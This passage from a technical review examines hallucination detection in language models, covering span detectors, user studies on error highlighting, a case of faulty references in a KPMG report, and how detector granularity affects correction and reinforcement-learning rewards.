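The best of four models, which included GPT-4o and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro, reached an F1 of 0.67. Newer models would probably do better. The models often reported omissions as errors, although they were instructed to check only the claims in the summary. They also tended not to flag statements that were true but absent from the source, presumably because those statements matched their training data. GPT-5.4 might make the same mistake when it is used to check whether a human label is wrong.

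Some prompts had the model first decide whether the summary contained any error and then list the errors, while others asked for the list straight away. The two-step prompts tended to do worse because the models were too cautious about reporting errors in the first step, and any error in a summary they had judged correct was never listed. Systems that use a response-level detector to choose which texts to examine more closely can miss errors in the same way.

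Even with descriptions, people still have to agree on how many errors a text contains. For instance, when a summary invents the first names of two footballers, the researchers count two errors, but another annotator might count one. They also excluded summaries that were almost entirely invented, because listing separate errors in them made no sense. As with claims, someone would still have to match each description to the original words, which means choosing boundaries.

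### Span detectors trained by trial and error

Most recent progress on marking spans has come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that written reasoning hardly helped Qwen2.5 7B when the model had one attempt at marking a response, but helped a great deal when it had many attempts and they kept the best one. The model could evidently find the right spans, but not reliably, and reinforcement learning can make its good attempts more frequent.

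They used span F1 itself as the reward, with a reward of 1 if the response was clean and the model marked nothing. The training method compares each attempt with the others on the same response. If $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group, then training strengthens or weakens the attempt in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}.$$

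This turned out to favour marking nothing. Suppose the model checks a clean response four times and a faulty one four times, and marks nothing in two of the four checks on each.

| Response | Two attempts that mark nothing | Two attempts that mark something |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Rewards 1 and 1, $A$ = +1.00 each | Rewards 0 and 0, $A$ = −1.00 each |
| Faulty | Rewards 0 and 0, $A$ = −0.82 each | Rewards 0.6 and 0.2, $A$ = +1.63 and 0 |

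Marking nothing and marking something are each right for one of the two responses. Yet the average value of $A$ is +0.09 for marking nothing and −0.09 for marking something, because an empty list gets the full reward on clean text while an imperfect span gets only part of it. Over many training steps, the model learns to mark less. Disagreement over boundaries makes this worse, since a detector that finds the error but marks different words from the annotator gets a low reward.

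Su and colleagues halved $A$ for all attempts at clean responses, which in the example would favour marking. Reducing the reward for clean responses would not help, because dividing by $s$ cancels the change. With $A$ halved, their 7-billion-parameter model's recall on RAGTruth rose from 47.3% to 51.2%, its precision fell from 64.9% to 62.9%, and its F1 rose from 54.2 to 55.9.

Dong and colleagues, at the company Patsnap, added a larger teacher model to the training. When the detector does badly, it may receive feedback on its reasoning and a guiding question from the teacher, without the answer, and then try again. Its reward is lower if it needs several attempts. The exchange stops once span F1 exceeds a threshold such as 0.6, partly so that the detector does not learn the annotators' mistakes. After training, the detector runs without the teacher and reads each response once. The table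 gives their comparison on RAGTruth, with scores in percent computed over the pooled characters of all responses.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.7 | 71.1 | 42.9 |
| o3, prompted | 43.8 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| Su and colleagues, 14 billion parameters | 60.5 | 56.3 | 58.3 |
| LettuceDetect | 64.9 | 54.0 | 58.9 |
| Dong and colleagues, 4 billion parameters | 67.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |

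Dong and colleagues' detector scored 4.4 points higher than LettuceDetect. Ordinary fine-tuning alone brought the same small model to 58.7, and reinforcement learning without the teacher brought it to 60.2. Dong and colleagues repeated the test ten times and found a stable lead, but they trained each version only once. At response level, their detector had an F1 of 84.8.

GPT-5 found more of the human-labeled text than any other detector in the table, but less than a third of what it marked matched those labels. Some of the rest is surely false alarms, but some may be real errors that the annotators missed, or the same errors with wider boundaries. The trained detectors have seen thousands of examples of what RAGTruth's annotators mark and where they stop, so part of their lead probably comes from learning those habits. In *SHAM-Bench*'s results outside RAGTruth, GPT-5-mini did better than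 the fine-tuned detectors, which supports this explanation.

Yamada and Arase hide each word of the response in turn and use an encoder to try to recover it from the source. They classify the word as hallucinated if no part of the source matches well. On RAGTruth's question answering, this method finds 82.7% of the text marked as hallucinated, with a precision of 40.9%. It also returns the best-matching place in the source, which a reader can check. It is less accurate on contradictions, perhaps because the source then contains something similar. In a manual check, it misjudged 32 of 41 contradictory words, but only 12 of 71 words that had no basis in the source.

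Prompted models vary widely at this task. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* tested whether models could find errors that other models had inserted into English texts, without a source to check the texts against. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a detection accuracy of 84.9% and a span F1 of 73.0, while GPT-5.4 had 71.3% and 42.9. A language model decided whether two spans referred to the same error, so small differences in boundaries should have mattered less than in RAGTruth. GPT-5.4's low span score probably has another cause, such as errors it missed.

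New applications still seem to need their own training data. *ToolHACE* tested detectors on answers that models had written from the output of software tools. Small Qwen models trained on RAGTruth or PsiloQA reached a span F1 of at most 44, prompted general models reached about 66 to 68, and a small model trained on the ToolHACE data reached about 79. The dataset also includes answers that leave out something the user asked for. Omissions are not hallucinations in the usual sense, but they made up about a third of the naturally occurring faulty answers that the researchers collected from small models. An omission has no words to mark, so a span detector that finds no unsupported words will return the answer as correct.

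## What a coarse warning costs the person who checks the text

Someone who receives a warning about a text has to find the error before correcting it. How long the search takes depends largely on how much text the warning covers.

### Forty sentences, four errors

Take a report of 40 sentences. If exactly one is wrong, and a reader who knows this checks them in random order, the error is equally likely to turn up at any point. The reader checks an average of

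$$\frac{1+2+\dots+40}{40} = 20.5$$

sentences before finding it. But a response-level warning means that there is *at least* one error. A reader who finds a mistake in the tenth sentence still has to check the other thirty in case there is a second, so the search takes all 40 sentences, as it would without a detector.

Suppose instead that four sentences are wrong and a sentence-level detector has a recall of 0.75 and a precision of 0.5. It flags six sentences, three of which are wrong. A reader who checks only those six misses the fourth error, which is somewhere in the 34 unflagged sentences. Looking for it means checking all of them, which brings the total back to 40. The detector therefore saves work only if the reader accepts some risk of leaving an error in the text, although the risk per unflagged sentence falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 34.

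Each sentence can also contain several facts. The average in the CVS Health study was about five, which would give this report 200 facts. The table assumes that each faulty sentence contains one wrong fact, that checking a fact takes three minutes, and that the reader recognises every error they check. The last row is for a detector that marks single facts with the same precision and recall.

| What the reader checks | Facts | Time | Errors left |
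|---|---|---|---|
| The whole report | 200 | 10 hours | 0 |
| Six flagged sentences | 30 | 1.5 hours | 1 |
| Six flagged facts | 6 | 18 minutes | 1 |

The estimate in the last row is optimistic, because the small span detectors found faulty sentences less reliably than the sentence-level ones did on unfamiliar kinds of text. The other rows may overstate the time, since one source often covers all the facts in a sentence.

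False alarms take longer to check than real errors. In a sentence with five facts, one of them wrong, a reader who stops at the error checks three on average, but the reader has to check all five if the sentence is correct. It is also not always clear how to divide a sentence into facts. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt, Keim and Dennig, 2025) shows that human annotators and language models split the same text differently, for instance because it is unclear whose car "her car" is.

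### One label for the whole answer

Few people check everything an AI system writes. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American users, of whom 14 said they always verified the answers and 39 said they never did. The rest checked some of the time, most often by looking for more information online.

A label on the whole answer might help readers decide when to check, but people interpret such labels differently. The researchers also interviewed eight users about confidence percentages. Some took the number as the probability that the answer was correct, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. For the 40-sentence report, a reader who takes "90%" as the share of accurate sentences should expect four errors, while many readers who take it as the chance that the report has no errors would skip the check.

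Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a gardening, mathematical or medical question. Some answers came with a confidence label, a percentage or source icons, and others had no indicator. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the answer was correct. The indicators had small effects on the first ratings, which largely disappeared once people knew whether the answer was correct. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, so people could barely tell them apart.

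The comparison of indicator types is hard to interpret because it appears to combine the high-confidence and low-confidence versions of each. If "high confidence" raises trust and "low confidence" lowers it, the two effects would partly cancel out. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people react to a warning in particular. An older study, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), tested a general warning on answers from GPT-3.5. People who saw the warning disliked more of the content, but the warning hardly changed how often they liked or shared it.

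### Marked phrases and words

People generally say they like finer marking. Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025), in *Highlight All the Phrases*, ran two experiments with 208 participants in total. In the first, 104 IBM employees read an answer about Beyoncé's films next to a source text. About half the answer was wrong. They rated the answer without marking, then with several designs that showed how well each phrase or term agreed with the source.

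Participants preferred the design that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green. They found the answer easier to check than the unmarked version and trusted the system more. Greater trust is odd when half the answer is wrong, but it may reflect approval of the marking more than belief in the text. The researchers assigned the scores by hand, so participants did not face a detector's mistakes. The unmarked version always came first, which may also have favoured the later designs. The experiment recorded participants' opinions and did not measure whether they found more errors.

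Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, measured what people did. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding on their own answer. They were divided into four groups of 48:

- One group saw only the model's answer.
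- Another also saw a bar with the model's uncertainty about the whole answer.
- A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each.
- In the fourth, darker red shading marked words to which the model had given a lower probability.

| Uncertainty shown for | Participants' answers correct | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
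| Nothing | 65.7% | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| The whole answer | 61.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| Each argument | 64.6% | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Each word | 64.8% | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Neither accuracy nor time differed significantly between the groups. Word-level shading raised agreement with the AI by about six percentage points, whether the AI was right or wrong. Because the AI gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out.

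This null result is useful, but it doesn't show that locating errors is pointless. The shading came from token probabilities, which in HalluEntity were poor at separating wrong names and dates from correct ones. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) points out that readers need to know such highlighting shows uncertainty about tokens rather than about meaning. The groups also saw displays that differed in appearance and method of calculation as well as in the size of the unit. Participants had to accept or reject an answer, not find the error in it.

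Some participants called the shaded words an "attention guide" and others called them "visual noise". Programmers in the earlier *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) preferred marks on single tokens to coarser designs, but one similarly did not want to see "a sea of color".

A study of professional translators provides evidence closer to the task of correcting a text. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 translators correct machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, half working into Italian and half into Dutch. One group saw no highlights, and the others saw highlights from one of three sources: changes that earlier translators had agreed on, a trained error detector, or the translation model's own uncertainty. Not every translation error is a hallucination, but the job is similar because the translator compares a text with its source.

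The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as altered numbers and reversed statements. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of them than those without, but were not consistently faster. Compared with their own speed without highlights, two-thirds of the translators were slower with highlights on the biomedical texts, some taking twice as long, while two-thirds were faster on the social media posts. Most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although the results on the planted errors suggest that they had.

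### Errors in unmarked text

Precise marks could also do harm if readers check only the marked text. They would then be more likely to overlook an error that the detector missed than if they had received only a general warning.

In the 40-sentence report, three of the four errors are marked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader who sees these marks has a 0.9 probability of finding each marked error and a 0.3 probability of finding the unmarked one. Another reader has only a general warning and finds each error with a probability of 0.6. The reader with marks finds $3 \times 0.9 + 0.3 = 3.0$ errors on average, compared with $4 \times 0.6 = 2.4$ for the other. But the reader with marks misses the unmarked error 70% of the time, while the other reader misses it 40% of the time.

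Which outcome is better depends on how serious that error is. If each marked error does one unit of harm and the unmarked one does $w$ units, the expected harm left in the text is

$$0.3 + 0.7w \ \text{with marks,} \qquad 1.2 + 0.4w \ \text{with a general warning.}$$

The two are equal at $w = 3$, so with these numbers the marks do more harm than good only if the missed error is more than three times as serious as each of the others. A missed wrong dose could easily be that serious if the other errors are misspelled names.

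The translation experiment gives some idea of whether readers neglect unmarked text. Sarti and colleagues compared the highlights shown to one group with the edits of translators who worked without highlights, to see how much the same passages changed when the marks were not visible. The table gives the percentage of characters edited, calculated from the paper's ratios.

| Language and source of highlights | Marked text, highlights visible | Marked text, not visible | Unmarked text, highlights visible | Unmarked text, not visible |
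|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, earlier translators | 26 | 28 | 6 | 11 |
| Dutch, trained detector | 24 | 28 | 7 | 12 |
| Dutch, model uncertainty | 20 | 22 | 8 | 12 |
| Italian, earlier translators | 37 | 18 | 8 | 3 |
| Italian, trained detector | 28 | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| Italian, model uncertainty | 25 | 11 | 11 | 4 |

The Dutch results fit the worry. Translators who saw highlights edited the marked passages about as much as translators who saw none, but they edited the rest a third to almost a half less. The Italian results point the other way, because translators with highlights edited more of both the marked and the unmarked text, and roughly three times as much of the unmarked text.

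Each group had only three translators per language, so personal habits may explain much of this. The Dutch translators may also have made fewer optional changes, since not every edit corrects an error. Some translators reacted to missed errors by ignoring the highlights and checking every sentence instead of neglecting some. No group received a general warning, so the experiment doesn't test the comparison directly.

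The other experiments suggest that readers may treat a display as a substitute for checking. In the medical study, people who saw the diagram of arguments opened fewer links and made fewer web searches than those who saw no uncertainty information. Twelve people who saw the diagram did no checking of their own, compared with five of those who saw a score for the whole answer and four of those who saw shaded words. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram may have taken the place of outside checks. But it did not make people agree with the AI more often or significantly change their accuracy.

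Marks that signal support carry a different risk, because a marked fact can be correct even when the reasoning built on it is wrong. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlighted the facts in a question that its answer relied on, and 63 students judged whether answers were correct. The highlights made the students faster and better at recognizing correct answers, but also more likely to accept wrong ones.

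Green marks raise the same problem. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 26 creative professionals edit scripts with an AI assistant. In one version, coloured underlines showed how closely each quotation matched its source: green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one and red for a weak one. Participants trusted this version more. Those who looked at both low-confidence and green underlines hovered over a low-confidence one 3.2 times on average and a green one 0.9 times. They also opened more sources, 2.6 instead of 1.8, but the difference was not statistically significant.

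Of the 84 quotations marked low or medium confidence, 79 were wrong. The researchers did not check the other 1,256. If only 2% of those were wrong, about 25 errors would be under green lines, where participants looked least. Green meant only that the words appeared in the source, so an accurate quotation from an outdated document would still be green.

A program can also remove doubtful passages instead of marking them. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, compared both approaches with 148 people. Removing doubtful details, or replacing them with vaguer wording such as "another country", led to more trust than highlighting them, and people rated the answers just as highly. Human fact-checkers supplied the labels in this experiment. With an automatic detector, the extra trust could be misplaced, as Bouchard and colleagues warned about filtered responses.

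### Forty-five references in a KPMG report

In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, a report with examples of companies using AI agents. KPMG withdrew it in June 2026 after UBS, the NHS and others disputed its claims about them (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, had examined all 45 of the report's references. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* attributes the errors to an AI research tool, but the extent of AI involvement remains unconfirmed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026).

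GPTZero's tool judges one reference at a time, and it marked most of the 45 in red. The investigators still had to determine whether each source existed and whether it supported the passage that cited it. Checking that a source existed was difficult because the references had no web addresses and 40 of the titles were wrong. Most of the wrong titles seemed to be loose paraphrases of real ones, so the investigators had to search for the probable original and decide whether it was close enough. They could not do this for 12 references. For the other 33, they compared the passage with the likely source. The table combines their two sets of verdicts.

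| Verdict on the reference | Supports the passage | Partly | Does not | Not assessed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Unsure | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Hallucinated | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Impossible to determine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 14 | 12 | 45 |

Whether a reference was real and whether the passage had support often had different answers. Of the 16 references that GPTZero called hallucinated, six had a likely source that supported the passage, so only the reference needed correcting. Of the five real references, two did not support the passages that cited them. One was an article about UBS and Microsoft that does not describe AI agents. It would have passed a check limited to whether sources existed, although UBS was among the companies that objected to the report.

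A verdict on a reference can also be too coarse, because one footnote may cover a whole case study. The report describes the Austrian electricity company Verbund using AI agents that take account of weather forecasts, smart appliances and electric vehicles. The likely source is a press release about Verbund's investment in a Swedish start-up, Qurrent, which mentions none of these. "Does not support" is the right verdict, but an editor would still have to check the case study claim by claim to see what could stay. Another footnote seemed to belong two paragraphs earlier, so the correction would have been to move it.

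GPTZero did not check every claim, and it has a commercial interest in finding errors. But anyone can compare its verdicts with the documents it names, which they could not do if it had published only a single score for the report.

Some errors had no footnote. The report describes Sara, an assistant at the airline Emirates, as a mobile chatbot that can change passengers' flights. Sara is a robot and cannot change bookings. An editor who checked all 45 references would have missed this error.

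## What a coarse warning costs automatic filtering, correction and training

An editor can search a flagged sentence or document for the error, but a program without a finer detector can act only on the flagged text as a whole. Suppose again that the source says Belmar was born in Mendoza on March 9, 1941.

| Detector output | Actions it allows | Effect on the biography |
|---|---|---|
| The biography contains an error | Withhold it, generate it again, or refer it to a person | The reader gets nothing, a new text with its own risk of errors, or a delay |
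| The second sentence is wrong | Also delete or rewrite that sentence | Deleting it removes the false birthplace and the true birth date |
| "Ramos Mejia" is wrong | Also delete or replace the phrase | The date stays, with the right town or no town |

When the model rewrites the sentence, it might keep the date or change it, for example to May 9, because the sentence score does not show which part was correct.

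At the 5% error rate per claim used earlier, a system with a perfect response-level detector would need 3.6 attempts on average to get an error-free response with 25 claims, and about 169 attempts for one with 100 claims. Rewriting a sentence with five claims produces at least one error 23% of the time. Replacing a phrase puts only one claim at risk, though often a difficult one, since the model has already got it wrong. If the model has learned the wrong birthplace, generating the text again will repeat the mistake.

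### Telling a model where its error is

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* directly tests how much knowing an error's location helps a model correct it. GPT-4o mini received mathematics problems it had answered wrongly, along with its wrong solutions, and had up to three attempts to correct each one. The researchers varied only the hint.

| Hint | Correct after one attempt | Correct after up to three |
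|---|---|---|
| The solution is wrong | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Suspect paragraphs marked | 8.9% | 19.1% |
| Suspect words marked by the detector | 11.4% | 19.9% |
| Wrong words marked from the reference labels | 14.4% | 20.3% |

Finer hints worked better, but the final differences were small. If the sample was 236 solutions, which fits all of these percentages, the model corrected 40, 45, 47 and 48 of them, and marking words instead of paragraphs corrected two more solutions. The location mattered more on the first attempt, where the same calculation gives 20 corrections with no location and 34 with the reference labels.

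Even with the right words marked, the model failed to correct four-fifths of its solutions. In the same paper, the model solved each of these problems ten more times from the beginning. Taking the most common answer was right in 25.8% of cases, and choosing a solution by the detector's scores was right in 35.2%. Starting again therefore worked better than repairing the old solution, although it took ten new solutions instead of at most three. Restarting is riskier for a biography than for a mathematics problem, where only the final answer matters, because any fact that was correct in the old biography could be wrong in the new one.

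Stronger models might find the error without help. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took o3's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in them, such as a swapped name or a reversed cause and effect. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3 8B then revised the answers with different amounts of feedback. The table gives the share of planted errors that each model fixed.

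| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The stronger model did nearly as well when told only that an error existed. Naming the problem cut its failures from 10.3% to 7.2%, but each figure rests on a few hundred cases, so part of the difference could be chance. For errors like these, a strong model loses little if the detector cannot locate the problem.

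However, planted errors may be unusually easy to find, especially for the model that planted them. On answers that real users had complained about, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 70% of the problems without seeing the complaint and 89% with it. These figures are rough because the results were graded by a model that agreed only weakly with human annotators. Some complaints also contained the correction, so the 19-point gain is not all due to knowing where the error was.

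A system also has to decide whether to keep a revision. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took 205 planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only when given full feedback, and showed the fixed and unfixed versions to Gemini 3.1 Pro. It preferred the fixed version in 54.6% of cases. A system that compares whole responses can therefore discard a good correction.

Models can also locate errors themselves. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models looked for the faulty step in their own reasoning, went back to it and continued from there. Passing on their notes about what had gone wrong nearly doubled the improvement for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, but smaller models struggled to use them.

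### Editors that replace the faulty phrase

FAVA, the span detector in the MedHal-Loc experiment, also suggests replacements. It retrieves five passages from Wikipedia, marks the phrases to delete and writes new phrases in their place. In 2024, Mishra and colleagues tested it on biographies written by three models and measured FActScore, the share of facts that Wikipedia supports.

FAVA's edits raised the biographies' FActScore by 3.3 to 9.3 points, depending on which model had written them. The other editors often made the text worse. Biographies by ChatGPT started at 66.7% and rose to 70.0% after FAVA's edits, but fell to 58.6% after ChatGPT's own edits, 62.7% after ChatGPT's edits with retrieved passages, and 52.6% after Llama 2's edits. These editors are long out of date, but the test shows how much damage wrong edits can do. It does not compare units of feedback, because every editor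 had to find the errors itself. FActScore also ignores deleted facts, so some of FAVA's gain may come from cutting text.

The evidence mattered as much as the editor, because a program that detects that "Ramos Mejia" is wrong still needs evidence to replace it with "Mendoza". On one model's biographies, FAVA gained 1.7 points with a single retrieved passage and 7.6 points when the passages included the introduction to the subject's own article.

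Later systems have improved on FAVA's detection. In *FRED* (2025), which used FAVA's dataset, a fine-tuned Phi-4, a small model, came first and o3 came second. The F1 for o3 was 89.7 for deciding whether there was an error but only 67.2 for wrong entities.

In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to name the type of error, mark the span and write a corrected response in one pass. On responses with planted errors, it reached a word-level F1 of 76.0 for the spans and 78.0 for the corrections. The correction score is hard to interpret because it may include words that were already correct. In the paper's example, a response lists BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF as pre-trained language models, and the correction replaces TF-IDF with RoBERTa. If the score covers the whole response, leaving the error in place would still earn an F1 of 93, because 13 of the 14 words match.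 On several test sets, adding the location and correction made HAD worse at detecting errors than a version that returned only a yes-or-no verdict.

*OSCAR* (Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses diffusion language models, which start with every position masked and can fill the positions in any order, so they can rewrite words in the middle of a text and leave the rest fixed. OSCAR generates a response eight times in parallel, each time filling the positions in a different random order. It then masks the places where the versions disagree most and fills them again, using retrieved evidence if available. This raised average F1 on question answering by 8.3 points across two models and took about 1.3 times the usual computation.

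OSCAR rewrites 18.7% of tokens on average. In text like RAGTruth's, where about 5% of tokens are hallucinated, nearly three-quarters or more of the rewritten tokens would already have been correct. This is less wasteful than regenerating everything, but it can still change a lot of correct text.

The damage from automatic correction depends on the detector's precision. The best token-probability score on HalluEntity reached a precision of 0.38. If an editor fixed 80% of the wrong phrases it received and spoiled half of the correct ones, 100 edits at that precision would fix about 30 errors and create 31. *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026), on models that interpret satellite and aerial images, guards against harmful revisions during training by setting one part of the reward to zero when a revision makes the answer less correct.

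Correcting a phrase can also leave later errors that followed from it, such as the invented school in Ramos Mejia from the earlier example. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) replaces the faulty sentence, then removes later text that may depend on it, so that the model can continue from the corrected version. Even when the error is located exactly, correcting it may therefore mean discarding much of the text that follows.

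### One reward for a whole response

Developers also use hallucination detectors to train models, using the detectors' verdicts to set rewards in reinforcement learning. If each response gets a single reward, that reward applies equally to every token. When a biography gets a low reward for a wrong birthplace, training makes the correct birth date less likely along with the wrong birthplace.

A penalty on a whole response can fall mostly on text that is not hallucinated. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *BALTO*, found that hallucinated tokens made up 2.77% of a response on average when Qwen3 8B answered financial questions.

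Some of this harm cancels out over many attempts. Suppose four biographies all give the right date, but only two give the right birthplace. The date is then rewarded twice and penalized twice. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves that if the reward for a response is a (possibly discounted) sum of rewards for its tokens, the response's reward alone gives the right direction for training on average. Not knowing where the error is then adds noise to the training signal, but no systematic error.

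A verdict on the whole response does not meet this condition, because a text with five errors gets the same verdict as a text with one. It also gives the model an incentive to write less. A biography that omits Belmar's birth gets full marks, while one that mentions it risks losing them. The model can score higher by dropping the sentence, which also removes the true date.

### Rewards for sentences

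In an early experiment in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained two versions of GPT-2 to avoid toxic language, using the same program to score toxicity. One version received a single score for the finished text. The other received a score after each sentence for how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single score and to 0.081 with the sentence scores, which also produced more fluent text. The experiment did not test hallucination, but it isolates well the effect of scoring each sentence instead of the whole text.

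Wu and colleagues collected human feedback on answers to factual questions. Annotators rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so the factual reward was given once per sentence. Models trained on the detailed feedback made fewer errors of every type than models trained on people's preferences between whole answers. Both kinds of feedback took about six minutes per question to collect and cost about $1.65. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues paid $3.50 for annotation that took about ten minutes.

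Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, applied the idea to training on pairs of responses. In the standard method, DPO, training makes the better response of each pair more probable and the worse one less probable. For a response with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the quantity it raises or lowers is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \log \frac{\pi(s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of the sentence, given the text before it, under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the original model. In ordinary DPO, every $m_i$ is 1. Mask-DPO sets it to 0 for wrong sentences in the better response and correct sentences in the worse one, so training neither rewards the first nor penalises the second.

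With Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 68.4% after ordinary DPO and to 77.5% with the mask. The same detector chose the training pairs and graded these answers, which may have favoured the masked version. The FActScore for the same answers rose from 19.4% to 23.4% after ordinary DPO and to 25.6% with the mask, so the mask added about two points instead of nine.

Even with the mask, the model left out correct information. On biographies, a kind of text it had not trained on, its FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. The average number of wrong facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but the number of correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

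A sentence label is still too coarse for the Belmar example. If the sentence about his birth appears in the worse response, Mask-DPO makes both the true date and the false place less probable.

### Rewards for the wrong words

BALTO scores individual tokens. A language model extracts the claims in a response, checks them against the source and picks out the words that make a claim false. If a response has $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in correct claims, BALTO gives each wrong token $-1$ and each correct one $N^-/N^+$. With two wrong tokens and ten correct ones, each correct one gets 0.2. The scores add up to zero, so the response as a whole is neither encouraged nor discouraged.

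The table gives results for Qwen3 8B on the financial questions. "Information kept" compares the response with the original model's, and the last column is the product of the two scores.

| Training | Responses without hallucination | Information kept | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 100% | 34.6 |
| One yes-or-no verdict per response | 90.2% | 39.1% | 35.3 |
| Share of correct claims, one value per response | 91.7% | 51.1% | 46.9 |
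| BALTO | 92.5% | 57.9% | 53.6 |
| BALTO, penalising the whole false claim | 82.4% | 46.8% | 38.6 |
| BALTO, 20% of correct tokens mislabelled | 76.5% | 43.4% | 33.2 |

Using a yes-or-no verdict removed most hallucinations, but the responses lost over 60% of their information. BALTO had slightly fewer hallucinations and kept much more of the information. Penalising whole claims instead of the wrong words lowered the combined score by 15 points.

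In the same table, a single reward per response, equal to the share of correct claims, did better than either weakened version of BALTO. A more informative reward can therefore make up for part of the missing location, and a detailed reward with bad labels can be worse than a coarse one. False alarms do more harm than missed errors. When the researchers left 20% of the wrong tokens unpenalised, the combined score fell only to 48.7. People checked 90 responses and found that 81.3% of the claims the evaluator had flagged as hallucinated really were.

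Every kind of training lowered the smaller Qwen3 4B's combined score on these questions, from 57.1 to 37.3 with BALTO and to 19.1 with training on a yes-or-no verdict. BALTO reduced the loss of information but did not prevent it. *SARGO* (2026), a method for models that describe images, addresses this loss directly by also rewarding the model for mentioning at least as many of the objects in the picture as the original model did.

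### Catching an error before the sentence ends

Correction and training work on finished text, but to stop an error as the model writes it, a detector has to judge incomplete sentences. The HaDes researchers complained that sentence-level detectors cannot do this. Claim detectors cannot do it either, because a program can extract a claim only from a complete sentence, as Obeso and colleagues point out.

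With a sentence-level detector, a system could hide each sentence from the user until it passes, which would keep the user from seeing the error but add a short delay. With a response-level detector, the user would have to wait for the whole response, and by then the model would have built the rest of the text on the error.

Late checks can miss errors that early ones would find. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted 346 errors in the work of four AI agents that pass a report from researcher to analyst to writer to reviewer. Two detection methods together found 97.7% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 76.3% in the final version. The largest drop came when the analyst turned raw numbers into calculated ones, which are harder to trace back.

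Obeso and colleagues' probes score each token as the model produces it, with almost no extra computation. The researchers also used the probes to interrupt answers to short factual questions. As soon as any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped and replied that it did not know. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With it, the answers were more reliable, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. The researchers consider this trade-off impractical.

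Stopping the whole answer whenever the probe flags an entity also discards the information about where the suspected error is. This matters little for an answer of a few words, but false alarms would stop almost every long text. If a response contains 40 correct entities and the probe has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the response has only a 1.5% chance of passing without a false alarm.

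The alternative is to go back a few words, as *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) does for image descriptions. When the model names an object that the picture does not seem to support, the program returns to the point just before that word, blocks the word and its synonyms, and lets the model continue. A false alarm discards only that word and whatever followed from it, not the whole description. In Belmar's biography, though, blocking "Ramos Mejia" without giving the model a source might just lead it to write "Rosario" instead.

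*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) combines detection during generation with correction and training. One probe marks the factual details in the text, and another estimates whether each is hallucinated. When the second probe flags a detail, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and the system inserts the result into the text before the model continues. Other probes provide the rewards for training the model on this task.

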